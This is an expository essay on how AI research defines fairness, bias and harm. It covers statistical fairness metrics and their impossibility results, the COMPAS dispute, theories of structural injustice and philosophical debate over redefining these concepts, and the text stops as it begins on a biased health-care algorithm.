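# Redefining fairness, bias and harm in AI research to take account of social structure

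## How AI research came to define fairness, and why the definitions were challenged

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to make decisions about people. Such a model estimates from past records how likely someone is to repay a loan, do well in a job or get arrested again, and an official or a computer program acts on the estimate. Since the mid-2010s, a research field called algorithmic fairness has tried to define, usually in a formula, when a model treats social groups fairly. Over the same period, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and many computer scientists have objected that the formulas cover only one model and its data. They argue that if a society already distributes schooling, housing and police attention unequally, a model can satisfy the formula and still pass the inequality on. These critics want researchers to redefine fairness, bias and harm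 to take account of the social arrangements around the model.

### The vocabulary of prediction

A lender that wants to predict repayment collects features of each applicant, such as income and debts, and trains a model on past loans whose outcomes it knows. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here "repaid the loan", is called the label, or target variable. The label can differ from what the model is said to predict. Vendors may present a court model as a predictor of crime, but its label is usually a new arrest, and police miss some offenders and arrest some people who have not offended.

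A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, these include race, sex, religion and disability.

Most models produce a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the model flags a person. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. These three rates are calculated among people grouped by their actual outcome, while the positive predictive value is calculated among flagged people, as the share who turn out to have the outcome.

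Deleting the protected attribute from the data seldom prevents discrimination, because many other features correlate slightly with group membership and enough of them together can be used to infer it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Visits to Pinterest once correlated weakly with being female in the United States, and a whole browsing history predicts gender far better. Researchers therefore began comparing a model's results group by group.

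### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three families. In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute, Y is the label, R is the score, and Ŷ equals 1 when the model flags a person. P(… | …) is the probability that the first condition holds among people for whom the second holds.

**Independence** means equal selection rates. The model flags the same share of every group:

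P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Independence, which many papers call demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. A looser version requires one group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of another's. Some authors connect this version to the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, the legal term for an unjustified unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. Independence ignores who gets selected within each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies independence, but the carelessly chosen group soon acquires a bad track record.

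**Separation** means equal error rates. Among people who share the same label, the model flags the same proportion of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Defenders of separation care about who is harmed by mistakes. But separation relies heavily on the label, which here stands in for merit or desert. If the label reflects an injustice, equalizing error rates measured against it does little good.

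**Sufficiency** means that a given score has the same meaning in every group. For each score r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

Two criteria closely related to sufficiency are also common. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70% of the people in each group who are assigned a 70% risk have the outcome. Predictive parity is simpler and requires only that the positive predictive value be equal across groups. Ordinary training tends to produce at least rough sufficiency when the features reveal group membership, so a developer may be able to promise sufficiency while changing very little.

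### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose a model assesses two groups of 100 people. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second have the outcome. In both groups, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 20 |
| People without it | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 10 | 16 |
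| All flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 80% | 50% |

Separation holds exactly. Sufficiency fails, because a flag means an 80% chance of the outcome in one group and an even chance in the other. The cause is the base rate. Group 2 contains many more people without the outcome, so the same 20% error rate produces more false flags, and it has fewer true cases to set against them. With p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value (PPV) is:

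PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The developer could insist that a flag mean the same thing everywhere. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation in a form that shows the price, with FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If both groups keep a true positive rate of 80% and must also have a positive predictive value of 80%, group 2's false positive rate has to fall to 5%, or 4 of the 80 people without the outcome. A flag is then equally likely to be correct in either group, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2.

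In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved what researchers call the impossibility result. They considered a score that is calibrated within groups and for which the two groups have equal averages, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. Such a score can exist only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. A score that nearly meets these conditions must come from data that nearly fit one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies to any model, however sophisticated, and to human judges.

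When base rates differ, independence is also incompatible with sufficiency, and it is incompatible with separation if the label is yes-or-no and the score carries any information. Even a flawless model would violate independence, because it would flag 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2, though it would satisfy separation and sufficiency. Critics later used this contrast to test the metrics themselves.

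Psychologists who studied school and employment tests had worked on some of the same problems decades earlier. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is unbiased if knowing a candidate's group does not improve the prediction made from the score, a criterion close to sufficiency. Researchers in that period also discovered that some fairness criteria cannot be met together, as Weinberg (2022) recounts in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of critiques of AI fairness research. Weinberg draws on the historical work of Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell, who found that the search for an unambiguous formula gradually moved the testing debate away from the needs of politics and law.

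### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Broward County in Florida used the score, which runs from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and counted people as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

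Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those who were arrested again, 48% had scored low, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge, saying that the reporters had chosen statistics that don't account for the two groups' different base rates and that the scale was equally accurate for both. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica's own tables support the company on one point. They show that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher-risk were arrested again, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In the terms above,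 ProPublica had tested separation, while Northpointe was defending sufficiency.

Chouldechova showed that a score with predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates in the Broward data, because the base rate of rearrest was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Those unequal error rates can still do harm. If a higher-risk score added twelve months to a sentence, then by Chouldechova's formula for the difference in expected penalty, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants in the same position.

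The theorem takes 51% and 39% as given, and much of the later criticism starts with where those figures came from. Part of the difference may come from policing, since the label counts arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalysed COMPAS using causal inference and argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, which the model then makes worse. If they are right, accuracy against that label is a poor standard for judging the model. Another part may come from people's living conditions before any arrest. The three families of metric cannot distinguish between these explanations. As Barocas and colleagues point out, whether a model passes depends only on the joint distribution of the variables, which eight numbers fully describe if group, label and flag are all yes-or-no. A spiteful decision-maker and an unequal school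 system could produce the same disparity in those numbers.

### Disadvantage without a wrongdoer

Critics often turn to political philosophy, particularly the work of Iris Marion Young, to explain what those eight numbers omit. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. An agent goes out of his way to help her find a flat nearer her job, but the few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She can afford only places with a long commute, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. After two months, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there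 typically do. Sandy does not have the money and faces homelessness.

Young calls Sandy's position an injustice even though nobody in the story cheats her or treats her with contempt. Its causes are social, lying in the ordinary conduct of renters, lenders, brokers, developers, planners and many others rather than in any failing of hers. It is not a random misfortune either, since anyone could predict that a city with this kind of housing market will leave some people in her place.

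Social structure here means the lasting pattern of institutions, norms and resources that shapes the options of people in different positions. It includes the physical environment, such as where an earlier generation built highways. People also sustain it by responding sensibly to it. For example, families who move to suburbs for better schools help to improve those schools further, and take resources from the city neighbourhoods they leave. Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that such a structure produces, often without any single wrongdoer.

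Virginia Mantouvalou (2025) disputes the last part of that account in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice*, an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. She objects that Young pays little attention to law. Some statute allowed a landlord to evict Sandy, a mother of two, and other rules decided how much welfare support she could claim. Mantouvalou argues that a close look at those rules may show that the state is responsible for much that seemed to be nobody's doing. On this view, Sandy's disadvantage is still structural, but calling it "structural" should not be taken to mean that no one is at fault.

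Suppose a landlord had screened a prospective tenant with software trained on past rent payments. The software would use her empty savings account as a feature. Her risk of missing rent might well be real, and the score could be perfectly calibrated, but the calculation would leave out how the housing market had emptied the account.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that algorithmic fairness has mostly been a mathematical version of formal equality. Formal equality means treating people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects at the moment of decision, whereas substantive equality requires removing the social conditions that put some groups at a disadvantage. In Green's example, a college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but where schools are racially unequal, it also carries that inequality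 into the next generation of graduates.

### The challenge since 2018

Scattered criticism of the metrics began early and grew quickly after the COMPAS dispute. Weinberg collected 58 critical works published between 2015 and 2021, from fields including philosophy, law, anthropology and feminist studies. The search included only works explicitly framed as critiques, and most of the conference papers came from one computing conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency. The survey is therefore useful for identifying the objections but not for estimating how many researchers accept them.

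In 2018, according to Weinberg, Ben Green and Lily Hu challenged the assumption that a system is fair once it meets a chosen statistical criterion. They argued that using even an accurate and calibrated prediction of rearrest can punish Black defendants for having lived in circumstances that lead to crime. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a "framing trap", in which researchers try to guarantee fairness while modelling only part of the social system in which it has to hold. The same year, Anna Lauren Hoffmann traced the field's focus on individual bad actors and a narrow set of goods to American antidiscrimination law. In 2020, Alex Hanna and colleagues objected to the group variable used in fairness metrics, because the metrics treat racial categories as natural and interchangeable when they are the product of a social hierarchy.

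Some of the survey's nine themes have little to do with definitions, such as companies' use of fairness research to ward off regulation and the collection of data without consent. Weinberg is almost as critical of the proposed remedies. One team designed a metric for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once and demonstrated it on the COMPAS data. Weinberg objects that refining the metric leaves unexamined whether courts should be predicting rearrest at all.

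The criticism has since moved closer to the centre of the field. Green (2022) proposes a way around the impossibility result that starts by widening the analysis from the decision to the institutions surrounding it. Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook that sets out the three families, looks back on a little over a decade of work in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). Narayanan argues that fairness became the dominant concern partly because it gave computer scientists a clean technical problem and lawyers a new use for established law. Narayanan judges the movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions, but credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with some real fixes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

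## How researchers use these words, and what it means to redefine them

Most published research on AI bias does not define "bias", although calls to redefine bias and fairness assume that researchers already have definitions. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed a decade of research on bias in AI systems, including large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They searched the papers of four conferences and organisations in computational linguistics, AI and algorithmic fairness, screened 727 papers by hand and kept 189. Of these, 155 (82%) had no working definition of bias.

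In 61 of the 155 papers, the researchers gave an example of bias instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. In the other 94, bias meant whatever a metric measured. One paper defines gender bias in image retrieval as the normalised difference between the numbers of pictures of each gender. This can be computed, but it doesn't explain why equal numbers would be right. The available data also seems to have shaped the research. Four-fifths of the papers (151) dealt with gender, and 138 of these treated it as having two values, often because the existing labelled datasets did.

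Five years earlier, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) made much the same complaint in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found the motivations vague, inconsistent and lacking in moral reasoning. Of these papers, 32% gave no apparent reason why the behaviour under study would be wrong. The methods also matched the motivations poorly. Thirty papers cited allocative harm, the withholding of a resource or opportunity, as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

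Researchers cited that survey more than 1,400 times in under five years, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three later papers in their sample that defined bias with explicit reference to its advice. They conclude that the field has not taken the advice seriously. That may be right, but their evidence on the trend is weak. They give two different counts of recent papers without a definition (94 of 155 and 74 of 136), and neither shows whether the rate has fallen.

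Practice may also vary between specialities. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) found a concrete definition in 75% of the papers it reviewed, but clear normative reasoning in only 45%. Research on image generators has a similar gap. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers commonly test a generator against an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women, but seldom defend that ideal. Some say they are measuring bias when they are comparing the pictures with a standard of fairness, and others do the reverse.

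### Fairness in two literatures

Definitions of "fairness" are easier to find, but they differ by discipline. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences, including law, sociology and communication. All 45 engineering reviews define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results. Nineteen also treat it as a formal property of the system, which engineers can state mathematically and test. Twenty-three of the human-science articles treat fairness as a socio-political matter with a history, shaped by power and structural inequality. Seven of those articles argue that developers should refuse to build some technologies, such as surveillance systems, because no adjustment could make them fair.

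The contrast is probably sharper in this sample than in the disciplines as a whole. Articles entered the human-science group only if they examined the social impact of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, and the search terms included "injustice" and "critical data studies". The sample was therefore less likely to include lawyers who defend equal treatment or economists who favour measuring fairness by error rates. The study is better evidence that two vocabularies exist than of how many scholars use each.

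Fairness metrics also grew out of a field that seldom discussed social aims in its leading papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most-cited papers from two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values, or qualities that the writers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and quantitative evidence in 85%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need and 98% mentioned no possible negative effect.

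Most of those papers were not about fairness, and a paper on faster optimisation has little reason to mention justice. The sample also ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began to ask for statements on social impact. Still, the result helps explain why it was natural for fairness to enter the field as a formula, since researchers already justified their work by benchmark scores and a fairness metric is another score.

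### Three questions about a word

Surveys record how people use a word, but usage alone cannot settle what the word ought to mean. In *What Are We Talking About?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2005) separates three questions that people tend to run together. The first is what speakers have in mind when they use a word, which one can study by asking for their judgements about cases. The second is what the word in fact refers to, which one can study by finding what the things people apply it to have in common. The third is what the point of having the word is, and which meaning would serve that point best. Haslanger calls this last inquiry ameliorative, and critics of AI research are engaged in it when they propose a new definition of fairness.

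Haslanger gives the example of a school district's rule that pupils are tardy if they arrive after the 8:25 bell. One morning, when the family was running late, her son told her not to worry because no one was ever tardy on Wednesdays. On Wednesdays, his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. Haslanger calls the official, public idea the manifest concept and the one that people follow in practice the operative concept. Someone conducting an ameliorative inquiry would ask whether the school needs a category of tardiness at all and, if it does, which rule would achieve the category's legitimate purpose.

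The engineering definition of fairness forbids outcomes that "unjustly" favour or harm people. In practice, engineers check whether the difference between two rates is small. The rates are easy to calculate, but someone has already had to decide which differences are unjust.

Philosophers describe that decision as a choice between conceptions, which are more specific interpretations of a shared general concept. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, give the example of justice, which has retributive, social and procedural conceptions. They argue that anyone choosing a fairness metric should first say why the concept is worth having, then defend a conception suited to the setting, and only then look for a metric. A court might have reason to emphasise consistent procedure, and a hospital to emphasise access to care. On their account, selecting a metric is already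 a form of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing and improving concepts.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to other terms in the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the best conception of "AI safety" covers social harms such as bias and surveillance as well as catastrophes.

### What "sexual harassment" changed

The term "sexual harassment" shows what new language can accomplish. In 1974 Carmita Wood left an office job at Cornell University after a senior physicist had repeatedly groped her. She applied for unemployment benefits, but the state turned her down, saying she had left for personal reasons. The activists who took up her case found that many other women had similar stories but no common name for the experience, and in 1975 they settled on "sexual harassment".

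Sexual harassment existed long before it had a name. Until it was named, each woman had to describe her experience from scratch, and officials could classify it as flirtation or a personality clash. The name let women compare cases, gather evidence and demand a policy.

"Sexual harassment" was a new term with no earlier definition, so it supports redefinition only indirectly. The court cases that followed are a closer parallel. American law already prohibited discrimination because of sex, but several federal judges in the mid-1970s dismissed harassment claims as complaints about one supervisor's private behaviour. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1979 that harassment was sex discrimination because it drew on women's subordinate position at work and reinforced it. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a hostile working environment created by sexual harassment could violate the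 statute. The statute's wording had not changed, but courts could now apply it to a wrong that earlier judges had excluded. This change required organisers, plaintiffs and lawyers, and without them a better definition might have had no effect outside academic journals.

### The case for redefining fairness

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. People act on the word "fair". Its definition affects which systems developers build and which ones institutions accept.
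2. The present definition misses an injustice that matters to the people who rely on the word.
3. Another definition would serve the legitimate purposes of the word better.

If all three hold, researchers have a reason to change the definition.

The claim about action has good support. Of the 45 engineering reviews that Valença and de Souza Santos examined, 39 describe techniques that alter an algorithm or model to make it fairer, and 11 describe software toolkits with built-in fairness objectives. When a developer picks a metric from such a toolkit, a definition becomes a target for the program, and an organisation can then report that the system met it.

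Critics can point to injustices that comparisons between groups miss. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, return to the dispute over COMPAS, which was about differences between Black and white defendants. The score misclassified a large share of both groups, and someone jailed because of a bad prediction has a complaint even if the score is equally bad for everyone. Green and Hu also observe that sentencing has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, while the score measures only the risk of reoffending. A judge who relies on it may give that risk more weight than the law intended, and comparing error rates would not reveal this.

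These omissions are real, but they do not by themselves show that "fairness" should be redefined. A defender of the metrics could keep "fairness" for comparisons between groups and use "justice" for the rest. Green and Hu come close to allowing this, since they call the labels on particular metrics harmless and object to the belief that satisfying a metric is all that fairness requires. Plainer labels, such as "equal error rates", would answer much of their complaint without redefinition. The critics' best response is the practical point that people who hear "this system is fair" are unlikely to add "in one narrow sense", so they will credit a system that meets the narrow definition with being fair in the broad sense.

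Whether a rival definition would do better is partly an empirical question. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite lending simulations in which Lydia Liu and colleagues required equal selection rates across groups. In many runs, the lender met the requirement by giving members of the disadvantaged group loans they could not repay, and the defaults left them worse off. A definition aimed at equality can therefore harm the people it was meant to help. Anyone who claims that a rival definition is better has to argue for it in each setting, with some account of the consequences.

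### Does a new definition change the subject?

In the 1960s the philosopher P. F. Strawson raised an objection that applies to any project of redefinition. Rudolf Carnap had recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones fit for science, a method he called explication. Strawson thought this did not help someone puzzled by the everyday concept, and compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

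Suppose a defendant asks whether COMPAS treated her fairly. She may want to know whether a white defendant with the same record would have received the same score. A critic's reply that the courts pass along the effects of segregated housing may be true and important, but it doesn't answer her question.

Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, replies that the objection assumes a concept cannot come to cover different things and remain the same concept. Her counterexample is the metre. Since 1798 scientists have fixed its length in at least six ways, some with slightly different results, because they wanted a more stable and usable standard. It is reasonable to say that they corrected the metre rather than replaced it with another unit, because the old and new standards were supposed to do the same job. Haslanger makes a similar point about legal marriage, whose content changed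 when the law admitted same-sex couples.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions in any useful sense. On his view, "freedom" is useful because people care about freedom and need a word for it, and it has no further function that could be used to test a definition. Haslanger draws on a response by Amie Thomasson, who compares concepts to species in an ecosystem. A species can have a function without anyone having designed it, and we can likewise ask what a concept lets people do that they could not do as well without it.

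Haslanger admits that the metre is an easy case, since people stipulated its length for a purpose they agreed on. Fairness metrics are also stipulated, so the comparison suits them better than it suits most everyday words. But agreement on their purpose is harder to find, and people also dispute who has the authority to set it. If both sides want the word to identify systems that unjustly hold people back, a structural definition can count as a correction. If one side wants it only to judge the conduct of whoever makes the decision, the structural definition changes the subject for them, and a second word may cause less confusion. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that "bias" is an incomplete diagnosis of language models' peculiarities and offers "positionality" as another term.

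### Verbal disputes and hidden politics

People who mean different things by "fair" may only seem to disagree. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the rancour over COMPAS to participants not making clear how they were assessing fairness. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes debates on algorithmic bias as cycles of equivocation in which people talk past one another.

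David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind and language, has proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by barring the contested word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If ProPublica and Northpointe had accepted each other's figures and stopped using "fair" and "biased", they would still have faced the question of whether a court should use a score with such unequal error rates, and the answer determines who waits for trial in jail. Their dispute was therefore not merely verbal, though clearer terms would have shortened it.

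Another objection is that redefinition covertly introduces a political position. If "fair" comes to mean "reduces structural inequality", then anyone who defends identical treatment loses the argument by definition. Supporters of the new meaning seem to have assumed what they should have argued for.

Supporters usually answer that the old definitions are political too. Green and Hu say that any rule of fairness depends on judgements about what a system is for and what people are entitled to. That is a fair point about neutrality, but it doesn't show that the critics' own politics are correct. A better answer is that ameliorative analysis requires its user to state which purposes the word should serve, so an opponent can reject those purposes openly. *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis* finds a political dimension in Carnap's method as well as Haslanger's, since improved versions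 of everyday concepts can contribute to social reform. The charge of smuggling in politics is justified when a writer uses the new meaning without stating its purpose, and equally justified when a developer does the same with a metric.

### A formula is a redefinition too

Many people would accept the maxim that similar people should be treated similarly. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned it into mathematics. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the different decisions that a system gives person x. Let D measure how far apart two people's treatment is, and let d measure how different the two people are for the task in hand. The system is fair to individuals if, for every pair of people x and y:

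D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The gap in how two people are treated may not exceed the distance d between them, so what the rule allows depends on how d is defined. Suppose one college applicant has a test score of 1400 from a school where the average is 1250, another has 1300 from a school where the average is 1150, and every 100 points of difference counts as a distance of 0.2. If d compares raw scores, the applicants are 0.2 apart, and the college may give the first a 60% chance of admission and the second 40%. If d compares how far each applicant scored above their school's average, both are 150 points above it, so the distance between them is zero and they must have the same chance.

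Both versions use the same inequality, so the dispute between formal and substantive equality, over whether the college should take unequal schooling into account, becomes a dispute over how to choose d. Green and Hu call replacing a similarity maxim with a similarity metric a "technical sleight-of-hand". People can agree on the maxim because it leaves open the disputed question of which features make two people similar. The criticism is somewhat hard on Dwork and colleagues, who presented the metric as hypothetical and wanted it to be open to public discussion. It applies more strongly to a developer who takes d from whatever data are available and calls the result fair.

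Green and Hu find the same shift in meaning in how researchers talk about the impossibility result. Researchers who call it "the impossibility of fairness" treat a few statistical measures as the whole ideal of fairness, and the phrase can make further moral argument look pointless.

Brusseau (2025), who has no sympathy for structural definitions, makes one of the harshest attacks on this habit in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, complaining that in statistical fairness "math creates ethics". On this view, researchers set two rates equal and treat that equality as if it established fairness, when they should have decided what fairness is before choosing any mathematics. Brusseau asks how anyone could collect twenty-one definitions of fairness, as a well-known conference tutorial did, without already having some idea of what qualified a formula for the list.

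Brusseau wants researchers to abandon statistical fairness altogether and follow Aristotle's principle of treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their inequality, with individuals taking priority over groups. But like the similarity maxim, Aristotle's principle does not determine whether the applicant with 1300 and the applicant with 1400 are equals. A college that adopted it would still have to decide whether their schools should count.

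## How a fairness metric can take existing inequality as its baseline

Separation and sufficiency both compare a model's output with the label. If the label is an exam grade, a developer who adopts either metric has already decided to count in full any effect of unequal schooling on that grade. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) proposed a simple test for identifying metrics that work this way.

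### The perfect-classifier test

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces every label in the data (Ŷ = Y) always satisfies it, whatever inequality the labels contain. They call a metric bias-transforming if such a classifier can fail it.

Separation and sufficiency are bias-preserving because a perfect classifier satisfies them. It makes no errors in any group, and every case it flags is flagged correctly. The same classifier selects each group at its base rate, so it violates independence when base rates differ, which makes independence a bias-transforming metric.

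Suppose an employer has records on 100 people in each of two groups, with 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2 labeled as qualified.

| Perfect classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Labelled qualified but rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Selected but not labelled qualified | 0 | 0 |
| Share of selected people labelled qualified | 100% | 100% |
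| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

An auditor who checked error rates and precision would find nothing wrong, while one who checked selection rates would find that group 2's rate is half of group 1's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Neither check would explain why only 30 people in group 2 have the label.

Real models make mistakes, and the mistakes change the result. If a model satisfies separation, the gap between the two selection rates is:

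(TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the employer would select 56 people from group 1 and 38 from group 2. The gap is then 18 percentage points instead of 30, but only because the model rejects some qualified people and selects some unqualified ones. As the model improves, the gap widens towards the 30 points in the labels.

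The impossibility theorem does not apply when prediction is perfect, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that choosing between separation and sufficiency is an engineering decision about how to distribute errors. In their view, the long argument over COMPAS was about which of two metrics to use, both of which take the arrest labels as given.

### Thirteen of twenty metrics

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review of the field and classified 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven of these pass without qualification, including predictive parity, calibration and equal false positive rates. Of the other two, one requires leaving the protected attribute out of the model, and the other requires the same decision for people who differ only in that attribute. A perfect classifier satisfies both if it can predict perfectly without using the attribute explicitly.

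The seven bias-transforming metrics are independence, a conditional version of it, the similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues, and four metrics based on causal models. One of the causal metrics, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person would have received the same decision if their race or sex had been different.

The conditional version of independence requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. Separation has the same mathematical form, with the label as the chosen respect. A lender who conditions on salary can expect to be asked why salary justifies unequal treatment, but one who uses separation may never have had to defend conditioning on past repayment. Wachter and colleagues want the choice defended in both cases. They argue from EU non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming at substantive equality. Maximilian Kasy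 and Rediet Abebe reached a similar result about decision-makers who maximise profit.

Passing the test for a "bias-transforming" metric does not show that the metric corrects for existing inequality, though. Wachter and colleagues admit that a developer may pick convenient variables to condition on. In a city where women earn less, a lender could approve men and women at the same rate within each salary band and still lend to far fewer women. Dwork and colleagues' rule also counts as bias-transforming, even if the college measures similarity by raw test scores and so ignores the applicants' schools.

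Even plain independence takes the existing pool of applicants as given. Suppose 100 people from group 1 apply to a company, but its reputation keeps most of group 2 away and only 20 of them apply. A selection rate of 60% then yields 60 recruits from group 1 and 12 from group 2. The company satisfies independence even though its past conduct still shapes its workforce.

### What the labels are assumed to show

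Whether it is wrong to preserve the difference between 60 and 30 depends on what the labels record. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) offered terms for discussing this question. They distinguish the qualities on which someone would ideally base a decision (the construct space), the available measurements (the observed space) and the decisions themselves (the decision space). For example, a college might want to admit students with perseverance. It cannot observe perseverance, so it uses a questionnaire to decide whom to admit.

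Friedler and colleagues adopt Dwork and colleagues' maxim that similar people should be treated similarly, and take "similar" to mean close in the ideal qualities. Because nobody can observe these qualities, a developer can't check directly whether two people are similar and has to assume something about the qualities instead. The paper sets out two opposed assumptions.

The first is "what you see is what you get", the view that measurements reflect the qualities they are meant to capture almost without distortion, so a difference in scores is a real difference. If this is true, a developer can achieve fairness by treating people with similar measurements similarly. Friedler and colleagues add a technical exception for yes-or-no decisions, because any cutoff will separate some people who are almost identical.

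The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large difference in their scores must come from how those qualities are measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for Black test-takers. Equal selection rates correct for such measurement errors if the assumption is true, but disadvantage the group with more of the relevant qualities if it is false.

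The paper allows a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups do differ by the time of the decision, but the college should disregard the difference because it comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the local school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that the moral questions are not the same. They add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, and use "life's bias" for whatever makes groups with equal potential end up with different abilities. They take an example from Reuben Binns, in which women have repaid loans less often than men. If this is because lenders gave men more leeway over late payments, the records misrepresent how reliable women are. If it is because women are more often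 single parents, the records are correct and the cause is how society arranges childcare.

The employer's table could have either sort of history:

- **Mismeasurement.** Sixty people in each group could do the job well, but the label was "passed probation", and hostile supervisors failed 30 capable members of group 2.
- **A real difference produced by injustice.** The supervisors were fair, but group 2 had worse schools, and only 30 of its members had learned the necessary skills.

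Every metric gives the same result in both cases, but the remedies differ, because a better label would remove the gap in the first case and not change it in the second. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a case of the second kind in a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Among people who would repay a loan, a lender might approve the same share of disabled and non-disabled people, which satisfies the true-positive half of separation. But if employers avoid hiring disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the metric will not measure that effect.

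### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

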